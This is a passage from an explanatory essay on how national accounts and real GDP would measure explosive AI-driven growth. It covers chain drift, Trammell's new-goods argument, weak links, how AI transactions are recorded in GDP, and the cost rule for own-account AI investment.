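Linking every week or every day brings the result closer to 8.7% as long as prices and quantities each keep moving in one direction. The United Nations, in its chapter on prices and volumes, recommends annual chaining because forces such as technical progress and rising incomes seldom go into reverse. When prices and quantities fluctuate, chaining can be less accurate than comparing the first and last periods directly.

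Suppose customers normally buy ten units of AI services a month at $1 each and spend $10 on other goods, whose price never changes. One month, providers halve the price of AI services, and customers run jobs they had planned for later.

| Month | Price of AI services | Units of AI services | Units of other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | $0.50 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | $1 | 1 | 10 |
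| 4 | $1 | 10 | 10 |

Months 1 and 4 are identical, so a direct Fisher comparison shows no change. But a chain of monthly Fisher indexes shows prices falling by 11% and real output growing by 13%. The price cut gets more weight than the rise back to $1 because customers buy so much during the sale and so little right afterwards. With one such sale every quarter, the chained index would show growth of 62% a year in an economy that isn't growing.

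Statisticians call this gap between chained and direct comparisons **chain drift**. It became a serious problem when they gained access to scanner data, which are shops' records of what they sell at the till. In *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes*, Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2011) studied 19 categories of supermarket goods and compared chained price indexes calculated from data grouped over different lengths of time. For a superlative index, the class that includes Fisher and Törnqvist, the estimates of price change differed by between 0.28% and 29.73% depending on the grouping. For a non-superlative index, the largest difference was over 46,000%. Grouping the data by month, and in some cases even by quarter, did not remove the drift.

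To fix this, they adapted a *multilateral* index, which uses the prices and quantities of many periods at once. Economists first developed such indexes to compare countries, which have no natural order for chaining (Diewert and Fox, 2017, *Substitution Bias in Multilateral Methods for CPI Construction using Scanner Data*).

The most widely adopted version among early users of scanner data is GEKS-Törnqvist, which the UK's Office for National Statistics explains in *How multilateral index methods help us understand grocery scanner data* (2026). To compare January with May, a statistician calculates Törnqvist indexes from January to May through each month in the window, then takes their geometric average. If May is identical to January, the second half of each route cancels the first, and the index shows no change.

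The ONS uses a 25-month window and began applying the method to groceries in March 2026. Each new month starts a new window, and splicing the windows together brings back some drift, though less with a longer window. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025) compared the leading methods on 178 product categories and write that none is universally accepted.

GEKS prevents drift by including comparisons between distant months, but those comparisons fail when a good grows very fast. In the 1% economy, a GEKS index built from Fisher indexes shows output tripling over the thirteen months from one January to the next. One built from Törnqvist indexes shows growth of 8.7%, because the share of spending on AI services never changes. The choice of formula barely matters for groceries, where ONS found that the two annual rates were nearly always within half an index point of each other.

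Seasonal swings are another obstacle. The United Nations chapter on prices rules out chaining monthly or quarterly data that are not seasonally adjusted. Seasonal adjustment usually requires at least three years of stable seasonal patterns, according to the United Nations, and an economy that doubles every month would double 36 times in three years.

### What statisticians do under high inflation

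Countries with very high inflation have had to produce accounts in which values change several-fold within a year, though because of prices rather than output. The standard guide is the OECD's *Inflation Accounting*, which Peter Hill prepared in 1996. According to Poveda, in *The challenges and compilation of national accounts under a high inflation regime*, the guide counts inflation as high when prices more than double in a year. Poveda describes Argentina's experience, where consumer prices rose by about 6,500% in the seven and a half years from December 2016, doubling every 15 months on average.

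Under high inflation, money in January and money in December are effectively different units, so adding them gives too much weight to whatever happens late in the year. The United Nations observes that a short hyperinflation poses the same measurement problems as a much longer period of low inflation. Similarly, a year in which output doubles every month is as hard to measure as centuries of growth at 3%.

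The SNA suggests restating transactions in the purchasing power of a single month. The OECD manual calls the results constant price level accounts, and Lal quotes its advice to use them even when inflation is only moderate. If quantities double while prices stay the same, no restatement is needed. But if output doubles every month while total spending stays constant, prices halve every month. January then accounts for a twelfth of the year's spending but only 1/4,095 of its output. Restating January's sales in December's prices corrects this mismatch.

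Both guides recommend accounts for periods shorter than a year, and of their remedies this one applies most directly to rapid output growth. The SNA recommends quarterly rather than monthly accounts because monthly ones are often not feasible. If output doubled every month, a quarter would still contain three doublings.

Accounts for shorter periods can also disagree with the annual accounts. In Lal's example, a firm makes 100 tonnes of a good in the first quarter, when the price is $10 a tonne, and sells them in the second at $15. It makes 200 tonnes in the third quarter, when the price is $8, sells 80 at once and sells the rest in the fourth quarter at $12. At the prices when they were made, the goods are worth $2,600. An annual survey records sales of $3,580. The $980 difference is a gain from holding stock while its price rose, which the SNA excludes from output. Canada's statisticians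 preferred to publish both figures without reconciling them. With fast-falling AI prices, firms would make losses on their stocks, and the annual survey would understate output.

Some definitions in the national accounts use a fixed length of time, even when the accounts cover shorter periods. Under the SNA, a machine counts as a fixed asset only if firms use it in production for more than a year, even in quarterly accounts. If firms replaced their chips every eleven months, the chips would be intermediate inputs, which are subtracted from output to calculate GDP, even if output doubled eleven times while the chips were in use.

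Under high inflation, the error in a price index can be as large as the change in output, so the SNA recommends measuring quantities directly where possible instead of deflating spending. According to Poveda, Argentina does this for 89% of its real value added, using indicators such as tonnes of crops, megawatt-hours of electricity and the distance passengers travel.

This would work well for steel or electricity in a fast-growing economy, but badly for many services. Argentina measures the output of education and public administration by counting jobs, and Poveda notes that indicators based on inputs make it impossible to analyse productivity. If AI allowed schools to teach the same pupils equally well with half the staff, a count of jobs would show the output of education falling by half.

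The SNA also advises updating the weights frequently when relative prices change a lot, and encourages annual chaining. Frequent updating also makes sense when quantities grow fast, but a year is too long an interval, since a single annual link produces the 551% figure.

### How old the figures are when they appear

BEA published *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* on 25 November 2026, 56 days after the quarter ended. The report raised estimated growth from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%. BEA also publishes a third estimate for each quarter. It planned the one for the second quarter of 2026 for late September, about three months after that quarter ended.

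More detailed accounts take much longer to produce. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. The Census Bureau runs the survey behind the detailed US tables only every five years, and the tables then take years to build. As Binder notes, the most recent set in August 2026 still described 2017. In 2001, Lal reported that Canada produced its annual tables 28 months after the year they covered.

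| Statistic | Delay after the end of the period | Doublings, if the economy doubles every year | Every quarter | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP, second estimate | 56 days | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| US GDP, third estimate | about 3 months | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| Canadian input-output tables, 2001 | 28 months | 2.3 | 9.3 | 28 |
| Detailed US input-output tables, August 2026 | 8.6 years | 8.6 | 34 | 103 |

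If the economy doubled every month, it would grow to 3.6 times its end-of-quarter size by the time the second estimate came out. Dating every sale one day late would change measured quarterly output by 2.3%, whereas November's revision changed the level of third-quarter output by about 0.2%.

Changes in production methods affect the accuracy of input-output tables more than changes in the economy's size do. For example, a table can show how much steel goes into a car, and that ratio stays correct after any number of doublings if factories keep making cars the same way. Binder estimates the growth of an automated economy by assuming 2017 production methods, but expects new technology to transform production within a few doublings.

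Some data arrive much sooner, such as the daily or weekly figures on card spending and road traffic that the United Nations mentions. These figures don't follow national accounts definitions, but they can help statisticians make early estimates of GDP. If the economy doubled every month, a figure published a week late would be about a quarter of a doubling out of date.

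## Why new goods can hold measured growth down

Updating weights more often and publishing sooner would solve most of the timing problems. But Trammell argued in August 2026 that real GDP could still fail to register a technological explosion even if statisticians could observe every price and quantity at every instant. The technology that multiplies old goods may also create new ones. If people move their spending to new goods whose output grows slowly, the fast-growing goods lose their weight in the index.

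Trammell accepts that GDP and prosperity usually go together. People mostly live better in countries with higher GDP, and better in booms than in slumps. But he doubts that the link holds between possible futures. Given two possible futures for 2046, he thinks people today should often hope for the one in which GDP has grown more slowly.

People often complain that GDP leaves out home cooking, free software and better health. Statisticians could in principle fill those gaps by finding out what people would pay for the missing items, but that would not solve Trammell's problem.

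### When the index works

Trammell proves that real growth equals growth in utility when everyone has the same homothetic preferences. With such preferences, one can write a utility function U that doubles whenever the quantities of all goods double. Let xᵢ be the quantity of good i, gᵢ its growth rate and Uᵢ its marginal utility, meaning the extra utility from one more unit.

1. People buy goods until prices are proportional to marginal utilities, so good i's share of spending is sᵢ = Uᵢxᵢ / Σ Uⱼxⱼ.
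2. Because U doubles when all quantities double, a theorem of Euler's gives Σ Uⱼxⱼ = U. The share is therefore sᵢ = Uᵢxᵢ / U.
3. Real growth is Σ sᵢgᵢ = Σ Uᵢxᵢgᵢ / U. Since xᵢgᵢ is the rate at which the quantity of good i rises, the sum is the growth rate of U.

U depends only on the quantities people have now, so the index can't depend on how they got there. If people always spend half their money on each of two goods, a fourfold rise in one of them doubles the index, whether it comes before or after growth in the other. (A doubling of U doesn't mean that people are twice as happy, because U only ranks bundles of goods.)

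### When the route matters

With real preferences, a good's share of spending depends on how much people have of everything else. A starving person spends nearly all their money on basic calories, while a billionaire spends almost none of theirs on them. Measured growth therefore depends on which goods grow first.

Suppose everyone's utility is ln a + b, where a is the number of apples they have and b the number of books. People then spend a fraction 1/(1 + b) of their money on apples, however many apples there are. They start with one of each and end with 100 apples and nine books.

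| | Apples grow first | Books grow first |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Apples grow 100-fold at a 50% share: index × 10 | Books grow ninefold: index × 5 |
| Second stage | Books grow ninefold: index × 5 | Apples grow 100-fold at a 10% share: index × 1.6 |
| Growth in real GDP | 50-fold | 7.9-fold |

Statisticians in both economies have perfect data and update their weights continuously, yet their estimates of the same change differ by a factor of six. An economy could go out by the first route and return by the second. It would end up with one apple and one book per person, as before, but its real GDP would be 6.3 times as high. With enough such loops, real GDP could reach any figure. In a 2025 podcast from the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell said that real GDP "is not a quantity".

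According to *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026), economists have known since the 1970s that new goods can hold measured growth down, but they commonly ignore it. The paper proposes measuring living standards from the value people put on their own survival.

More of the same goods can improve life only so far. In the podcast, Trammell imagined an empire whose only good is horses, which people ride, milk and skin. More horses make life better, but never as good as the life of a middle-class American today. If the number of horses rose without limit, any index that doubles when output doubles would eventually rank the horse empire above modern America.

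### Food and string quartets

Trammell's first example has two goods. Food is the only good at first, and its quantity grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose quantity soon grows at a steady 1% a year. Each good adds to utility separately, but only up to a limit, because a person can get only so much enjoyment in one day from apples or from the same violin performance.

A simple function of this kind gives c/(1 + c) units of utility for c units of a good. Once people have plenty of both goods, doubling the quantity of one cuts its relative price to a quarter, so spending on it halves relative to spending on the other. Food grows four percentage points faster than quartets, so spending on food falls by about 4% a year relative to spending on quartets. The table starts in a year when people spend the same on each.

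| Years later | Food's share of spending | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 27% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2% | 1.1% |

Over the century, real GDP grows about fivefold. Without quartets it would have grown 148-fold, in line with food, even though people would have the same amount of food and no music.

The invention raises real GDP for a while, because the number of quartets rises from zero. But growth then slows towards 1% and stays there, so real GDP eventually falls below what it would have been with food alone. If the quartets later disappear, real GDP falls further below that level, even though people have exactly as much food as they would have had if nobody had invented quartets.

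Trammell offers two reasons why a future with more new goods might actually have slower growth. First, inventors can spread themselves too thinly. Suppose a fixed number of researchers can raise productivity by 5% a year when they all work on one good, and progress on one good doesn't help with any other. If they split evenly across ten goods, growth falls to 0.5%. Second, firms make new goods in small quantities at first, while the goods are still expensive. If firms learn mainly by producing, they may improve slowly at making them.

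GDP would still look like a good guide to prosperity in that world. At any date, countries with higher GDP would be able to buy more of every good, and in each country output and living standards would both rise over the decades. The usual evidence that GDP tracks welfare therefore can't show that the future with faster GDP growth is better.

New goods can also grow quickly. Semiconductors are newer than musical performances, and their output has grown much faster. A new good that grows faster than average raises measured growth, so the theory alone doesn't predict whether new goods will raise or lower it.

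### Every good becomes free, yet growth stays at 400%

In the second example, the output of every good explodes. Goods are arranged in an endless line, and each year the next unit of the line becomes free. Once a good is free, people can have unlimited amounts of it. Trammell compares this to old books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

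Let z be the number of years until a good becomes free. Its price is proportional to z, so the price falls steadily to zero. The utility from x units of a good is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which never exceeds 1.

1. People buy each good until its marginal utility, e⁻ˣ, matches its price. With the budget Trammell chose, that happens when e⁻ˣ = z, so they buy x = −ln z units. Goods that are more than a year from being free are too expensive to buy at all.
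2. Spending on a good is its price times its quantity, z(−ln z). Over all the goods people pay for, this adds up to 1/4, so the good's weight in total spending is 4z(−ln z).
3. As z falls, the quantity rises at a rate of 1/z a year. Its proportional growth rate is 1/z divided by the quantity, or 1/(z(−ln z)).

Real growth is the sum of weight times growth rate over all goods with z between 0 and 1:

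∫₀¹ 4z(−ln z) × 1/(z(−ln z)) dz = ∫₀¹ 4 dz = 4, or 400% a year

| Time until the good is free | Spending, relative to the average good | Growth in quantity, per year | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.18 | 2,170% | 400% |
| 5 weeks | 0.92 | 434% | 400% |
| 6 months | 1.39 | 289% | 400% |
| 11 months | 0.38 | 1,050% | 400% |

The output of a good that is about to become free grows faster and faster, but people spend less and less on it, and the two effects cancel exactly. The table looks the same at every moment, except that the goods in each row change. Real GDP therefore doubles every 63 days forever, even though the output of each good in turn goes to infinity.

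The 400% figure comes from how quickly goods become free. If they became free at 1/200 of that pace, real GDP would grow by a steady 2% a year, and every good people now buy would still eventually become free. Horii's theory of steady growth relies on a similar flow of new goods.

Trammell tentatively suspects that something like this explains why growth in the richest countries has been so steady for so long. Most growth once came from feeding more people, and it has since come from new kinds of goods. He cites evidence from the economist James Bessen that as important categories of goods became abundant, their share of total spending tended to rise, then fall as people approached having enough. That pattern fits the model, but it doesn't show that the two effects nearly cancel, and the exact cancellation in the model depends on the functions Trammell chose.

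### What full automation would do to GDP

Trammell would expect enormous growth once machines can do everything if new goods didn't complicate the index. His argument does not imply that growth will be slow. Suppose K robots can produce anything, including more robots, and each could build A robots a year. If their owners reinvest a share s of output, they add sAK robots a year, so the stock of robots and real GDP both grow at the rate sA. Better technology raises A, and growth speeds up until A reaches its physical limit.

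That limit is very high. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and Trammell sees no reason why robots couldn't do better, since each octopus egg has to build a whole octopus by itself, while robots could rely on long, specialised supply chains. He describes the resulting growth as six or seven orders of magnitude above today's. That is right for the annual growth rate, which would rise from about 3% to millions of percent, but a population growing that fast doubles every 20 days, which is only a few hundred times as fast as the world economy does now.

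He also considers a simpler argument, that if robots could do everything people do a hundred times faster, they could get through the next thousand years of economic history in ten. But some research can't be sped up by having more researchers work on it at once. Robots might also change what gets invented, and so change how the economy develops. The argument implies a hundredfold rise in the growth rate only if growth would otherwise have continued at today's pace for a thousand years.

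Trammell then gives his own probabilities for the peak growth rate, meaning the highest rate that lasts long enough for the economy to grow at least tenfold. If people automate everything, his middle 50% range runs from one to 12 orders of magnitude above today's rate. The low end is about 30% a year, and at the high end the economy would grow 30-billion-fold in a year, doubling every ten or eleven days. The range is so wide partly because nobody knows what very rich people would want. After 25 years of 30% growth, real GDP would be about 700 times as large, and by then people might care mostly about new kinds of goods or mostly about having more of the old ones.

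He puts the chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds GDP back, before growth has risen more than tenfold, at about one in three. His candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artifacts, clear flight paths for private jets, some aspects of governance, and the human touch. In the other two-thirds of cases, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate. Together these make even odds:

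1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

Trammell has proved that measured growth can stay constant, or fall, while technology improves enormously. The growth rate sA also follows by arithmetic, provided that robots can make everything and preferences are homothetic. The range, the one-in-three chance and the even odds are judgements, however, and Trammell says he is better at generating insights than at weighing them up. The even odds are also sensitive to the inputs. Halving the probability of a fixed-supply bottleneck would change them from 50% to 38%. Even the slower half of his forecast includes growth of up to 30% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

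### When the shortage is real

Economists more often expect slow growth for a different reason, which they call **Baumol's cost disease**, after the economist William Baumol. Factories need fewer hours of work to make a car than they used to, but a half-hour piece for four musicians still takes two hours of musicians' time. As rising productivity in factories pushes up wages across the economy, concert organisers have to pay more too, or the musicians will leave for better-paid work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to cars. If people don't readily give up concerts for cars, they spend a growing share of their money on concerts, and the whole economy's growth slows towards that of the part that improves most slowly.

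This resembles the quartet example, but the slow-growing activity in that example is an old one that people still have trouble producing. Trammell's new goods can slow measured growth even if robots do all the work.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea of such a shortage to production. In their model, output requires many tasks, and no task can fully replace another. Leaving aside differences in the tasks' importance, output is

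Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily firms can make do with more of one task and less of another. They set σ at 0.3. When σ is below 1, an unlimited amount of every task but one leaves output equal to the amount of the remaining task. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links", as a chain is no stronger than its weakest one.

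If machines suddenly performed some tasks without limit, and those tasks had accounted for a share s of costs, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks done without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of costs) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

The gain approaches infinity as σ approaches 1, so it depends heavily on the value of σ. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates weak links with computers. A phone today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could carry in the early 1970s, yet information technology still earns only a few percent of US value added because its prices have fallen so fast.

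Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might proceed when new ideas improve machines and the improved machines produce more ideas. In one version, automation continues as it has in US private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The first two columns of figures show how far output per person would exceed its current trend in the first version, and the last column shows annual growth in the second.

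| Source | Gain by 2040 | Gain by 2060 | Growth in 2040 at the computer industry's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, January 2026 | 4% | 19% | – |
| Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | 3% | 13% | nearly 10% |
| Jones, May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 13% |

In the March version, incomes become infinite before 2060 at the computer industry's pace, unless some essential tasks always need people. If automation continues as in the past, whether people keep a few tasks forever hardly matters for the first 75 years but matters a great deal later. Suppose all tasks are equally important, machines do 95% of them without limit, and people always do the rest. If σ is 0.3, output would rise 3.6-fold, and growth would then slow to the pace at which people improve at their remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

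The historical evidence behind these projections is thin in places. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one. They call this a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at their tasks. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The value of σ also changed, from 0.5 in Jones and Tonetti's January slides to 0.3 in March.

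Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints and many AI researchers don't. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks the economy needs in order to grow. The blogger also expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, limited mainly by energy rather than labour.

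That reply disputes how long the shortage will last and what will be scarce, not how weak links work. Jones and Tonetti's model allows explosive growth once machines can do every task. But a model with a fixed list of tasks can't show what Trammell describes. Jones and Tonetti treat new technology as new ways of doing old tasks, and note that adding a task to their model could easily reduce output, because it might be another weak link. In Trammell's examples, a new good is an extra source of enjoyment, and nobody needs it to produce anything else.

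### How to tell the two apart

Suppose AI appears to be transforming the world, but real GDP grows by only 3% a year. Spending shares alone can't explain why, because under either explanation people spend a growing part of their income on things whose output grows slowly.

A useful check is how many times over the economy could now produce the basket people bought before the change began. In the quartet example, people have 148 times as much food after a century, although real GDP has grown only fivefold. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people must always do 5% of tasks, the economy can produce the old basket only 3.6 times over, plus whatever people add by improving at their own work. Slow growth in that case reflects a real limit on what the economy can make.

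Trammell's beaches and artifacts fall in between. They are old and scarce, but production doesn't depend on them. If a government banned beach rentals, everyone would be worse off, but measured growth would rise because spending would move to goods whose output is growing fast.

| | A needed task is scarce | A scarce pleasure | Spending has moved to new goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Rewiring buildings, if only people can do it | Natural beaches | Quartets, once food is plentiful |
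| Can the economy make far more of the old basket? | No | Yes, except for the beaches | Yes |
| What takes a growing share of spending? | The needed task | Beaches | Things nobody could buy before |
| What if people could no longer buy it? | Output collapses | Measured growth rises | Measured growth rises |

Statisticians could apply this test roughly by tracking each item in the old basket to see which, if any, have stayed scarce, since an average over the basket could hide the one that matters. They would also have to check what is needed to produce the new goods. If people spend money on a new kind of therapy that only human therapists can provide, the shortage is still of human labour, even though the service is new, and the limit would disappear if machines learned to provide it.

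## Where AI output appears in the national accounts

An index can combine only the output that national accountants record. Before they weight AI services against food or string quartets, they have to decide whether a given sale or in-house project belongs in GDP. They count what goes to a final use (consumption, government spending, capital formation or exports) and subtract imports, because other countries produced them. They leave out intermediate inputs because the price of what firms make with them already includes their value. The same hour of AI computing can therefore add to GDP or net out of it, depending on who buys it and why.

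### What GDP records for each transaction

| Transaction | Treatment | Direct effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A firm buys AI services | Intermediate input | None |
| A household subscribes to a chatbot | Consumption | Rises by the price, less any imports |
| A household uses a free chatbot | No sale to record | None |
| A lab trains a model for its own use | Capital formation | Rises by the cost, less any imports |
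| A data centre installs imported chips | Capital formation, offset by imports | None from the chips |
| Robots build robots that their owner keeps | Capital formation | Rises by the robots' value, less any imported parts |

In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) give an example of the first case. A software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and writes a program that it sells for $100. The customer will use the program for a long time, so the $100 counts as investment. GDP is $100, not $125, because the AI provider adds $25 of value and the software company adds $75. If the provider doubled its fee and the program still sold for $100, GDP would stay the same, but $25 of value added would move from the software company to the AI provider.

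AI services that firms buy can still raise GDP by increasing what the firms produce. If the code generator lets the company write and sell two $100 programs instead of one, GDP is $200. The gain then appears in the software company's profits, and Highfill and colleagues note that nobody can separate it from other sources of profit.

The length of the contract also affects measured GDP. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, classifies a software licence as an asset of the user if it lasts more than a year. For practical reasons, it does the same for a one-year licence that renews automatically. If the software company had paid its $25 for such a licence, the payment would have counted as investment and GDP would have been $125, even though the program and the sales were the same.

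If a household pays $20 a month for a chatbot, $240 a year enters GDP as consumption. If an employer buys the same subscription for its staff, the subscription is an intermediate input. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) list other final uses in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. The Department of Defense running its models on Microsoft's cloud is government expenditure, and a foreign firm using one of Google's US data centres is an export.

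A free chatbot has a price of zero, so its use adds nothing directly to GDP. According to the United Nations, its cost reaches GDP through the revenue that funds it. Some suppliers sell advertising, and the advertisers pass the cost on in the prices of what they sell. Others charge more for a premium version to cover the cost of the free one. In both cases GDP depends on revenue rather than use, so ten times as many free conversations would leave GDP unchanged if revenue stayed the same.

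This reasoning assumes that the supplier's revenue covers its costs. Suppose a lab uses investors' money to rent $1 billion of domestic cloud computing for free users and earns nothing from them. The cloud company adds $1 billion of value, the lab subtracts $1 billion, and the total is zero. The free service's worth to its users needs a different measure, such as what they would pay to keep it.

When a firm develops AI for its own use, the accounts record an investment even though nobody buys anything. In another of Highfill and colleagues' examples, a telecommunications company does $50 of research on AI and builds $50 of customer-service software around it. GDP rises by $100, which the accounts record as the company's income. Carpinelli and colleagues classify the cloud computing that OpenAI buys to train a new model as investment in research and development (R&D). The same computing would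 be an intermediate input if OpenAI used it to answer business customers' queries.

The one-year rule for fixed assets applies to AI models too. If a lab retired each model after eight months, the cost of training it would no longer count toward GDP.

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that one rack of Nvidia's GB200 servers in a data centre costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, land, power and cooling. The rack itself costs $3 million. If a US company imports it complete, investment and imports both rise by $3 million, so GDP doesn't change. The land adds nothing either, because nobody produced it. That leaves about $1.4 million of construction and equipment that adds to US GDP if domestic firms supply it.

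Gross world product includes chips that Taiwan makes and the United States installs, because one country's imports are another's exports. A surge in AI investment could therefore look much larger in world output than in the GDP of the country that pays for it.

Robots built by other robots also count as output, even if their owner keeps them. The UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), a set of draft chapters of the 2025 SNA, includes all goods that producers keep for their own capital formation in the production boundary. If an owner's 1,000 robots build 1,000 more in a year and the owner sells none, the new robots add $10 million to GDP at $10,000 each, although the owner has earned no revenue.

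However, a process counts as production only if somebody is responsible for it. According to the same chapters, fish farming is production, but the unmanaged growth of fish stocks in international waters is not, because it is a purely natural process without human involvement or direction. By that test, statisticians would also leave out robots that multiplied without any owner.

Most of the work robots do at home would also go uncounted. The SNA excludes most services that households produce for themselves, such as cooking, cleaning and child care, but includes the work of paid domestic staff. If a family replaced its cook with a robot, the price of the robot would count toward GDP once. In later years, measured output would be lower by the cook's wages, even if the meals were just as good.

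An AI surge would raise GDP directly if it consisted of new data centres, robots and long-lived models, or of services that households, governments and foreigners buy. Other sales between firms would add to GDP only if they led to more final output. If AI agents at thousands of companies traded ten times as many services with each other, but the companies' final sales stayed the same, GDP would stay the same too.

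### How much AI adds to US GDP now

Imports make a large difference to estimates of AI's effect on recent US growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in US demand in the first half of 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtracted technology imports and got much smaller figures, which they compared with the contribution of consumer spending.

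| 2025 | US GDP growth, annual rate | Technology investment, net of imports | Consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | −0.6% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Second quarter | 3.8% | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Third quarter | 4.3% | 0.2 points | 2.4 points |

In the first quarter, technology investment contributed over one percentage point to GDP growth before imports were subtracted. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that its net contribution over the nine months was around 20% of GDP growth, though the rounded figures in the table give about 15%. Either share is large for spending that makes up about 4% of GDP. The investment bank Evercore ISI found similar results for the first half of the year, and estimated that the share would have been 70% without subtracting imports.

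Subtracting imports may remove too much, because US companies design many of the chips that Asian factories make, and some of the price of an imported server pays for that design. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may understate US value added if they don't fully record such income as exports of services.

Another approach is to add up the value added of the industries that make computers, process data and design computer systems. These industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in that half-year. These figures are higher than the investment figures partly because they include services that existing data centres sell, whereas the investment figures cover only new equipment and software. They also include a lot of ordinary information technology.

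AI services could soon matter more than building data centres. Carpinelli and colleagues found that cloud companies were charging $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for a rack that costs $4.5 million to install and only about $0.2 million a year to run. They infer that selling AI services from new data centres could add about as much to GDP as the investment in them has.

That forecast assumes that most of the services go to final users, whereas the United Nations chapter describes cloud computing as mainly an intermediate input. Purchases for training models do count as final, which supports the forecast's assumption. But nobody has data on how the services divide between final and intermediate use, and the intermediate share is likely to grow as more businesses adopt AI.

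Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), staff at the US Federal Reserve, extend the investment estimates into 2026 in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Because trade figures don't separate servers from home laptops, they scale the computer trade by capital goods' share of total trade in capital and consumer goods. They find that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, but the net effect varied a lot because imports offset much of the investment in some quarters.

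These figures are only a proxy for AI because the national accounts have no line for it. The software category includes payroll programs, and the power category includes electrical work for ordinary factories. Company reports have the same problem. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because the company also owns warehouses.

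After the November revision, the economist Menzie Chinn compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Chinn finds that the two made about equal and opposite contributions to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison excludes the construction of data centres and power stations, as well as what people and firms do with AI.

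In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, another Federal Reserve study, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has so far had little effect on total productivity, and that the recent rise in US productivity growth probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They also find that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

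### The cost rule

A model that a lab keeps for its own use has no selling price. Strassner explains in *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* that statisticians value purchased AI and data at market prices. They value what a firm makes for itself at cost, so a breakthrough inside a lab can leave recorded investment unchanged or even reduce it.

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion training a model and then finds a way to train an equally good one for $100 million. If it trains one more model, recorded investment falls by 90%, even though the new model is as useful as the old one. If it spends another $1 billion and gets ten such models, nominal investment is unchanged. Recorded real investment rises tenfold only if the statisticians' price index falls by 90%, and they have no market in which to observe that fall.

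BEA's new method for data shows how the calculation works in practice. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, estimates what US organisations spend on producing data and databases for themselves. The starting point is wages:

cost = α × Σ τWE

For each occupation, E is the number of employees, W is their average wage and τ is the fraction of their time spent producing data. BEA sets τ based largely on the skills employers ask for in job advertisements, for example at 40% for data scientists and 90% for data entry keyers. The multiplier α covers other costs, such as equipment, electricity and purchased services. To calculate it, BEA divides output by labour costs in two comparison industries, data processing and computer programming, and averages the ratio over ten years.

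If a firm employs ten data scientists at $150,000 each and α is 2, its investment in data is 2 × 0.4 × $1.5 million = $1.2 million. If AI then takes over half of this work across the economy and costs as much as the people it replaced, the true cost is still $1.2 million, but the firm's data scientists now cost $750,000. If the ratio in the comparison industries doubles to 4, α, the ten-year average, rises only to 2.2 in the first year, so the formula gives 2.2 × 0.4 × $750,000 = $660,000. Recorded investment falls by 45% even though the firm produces the same data at the same cost.

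To calculate real investment, BEA then needs a price index. It can't use sale prices, so it estimates one:

price change = growth in input costs − average productivity growth over five years

The second term allows for workers and machines getting more done, using productivity growth in the same two comparison industries, data processing and programming. Real investment therefore grows as fast as the inputs plus the productivity growth of firms in those industries in general. If a lab's researchers became ten times as productive while productivity in those industries kept growing by 2% a year, the lab's measured productivity growth would still be 2% a year.

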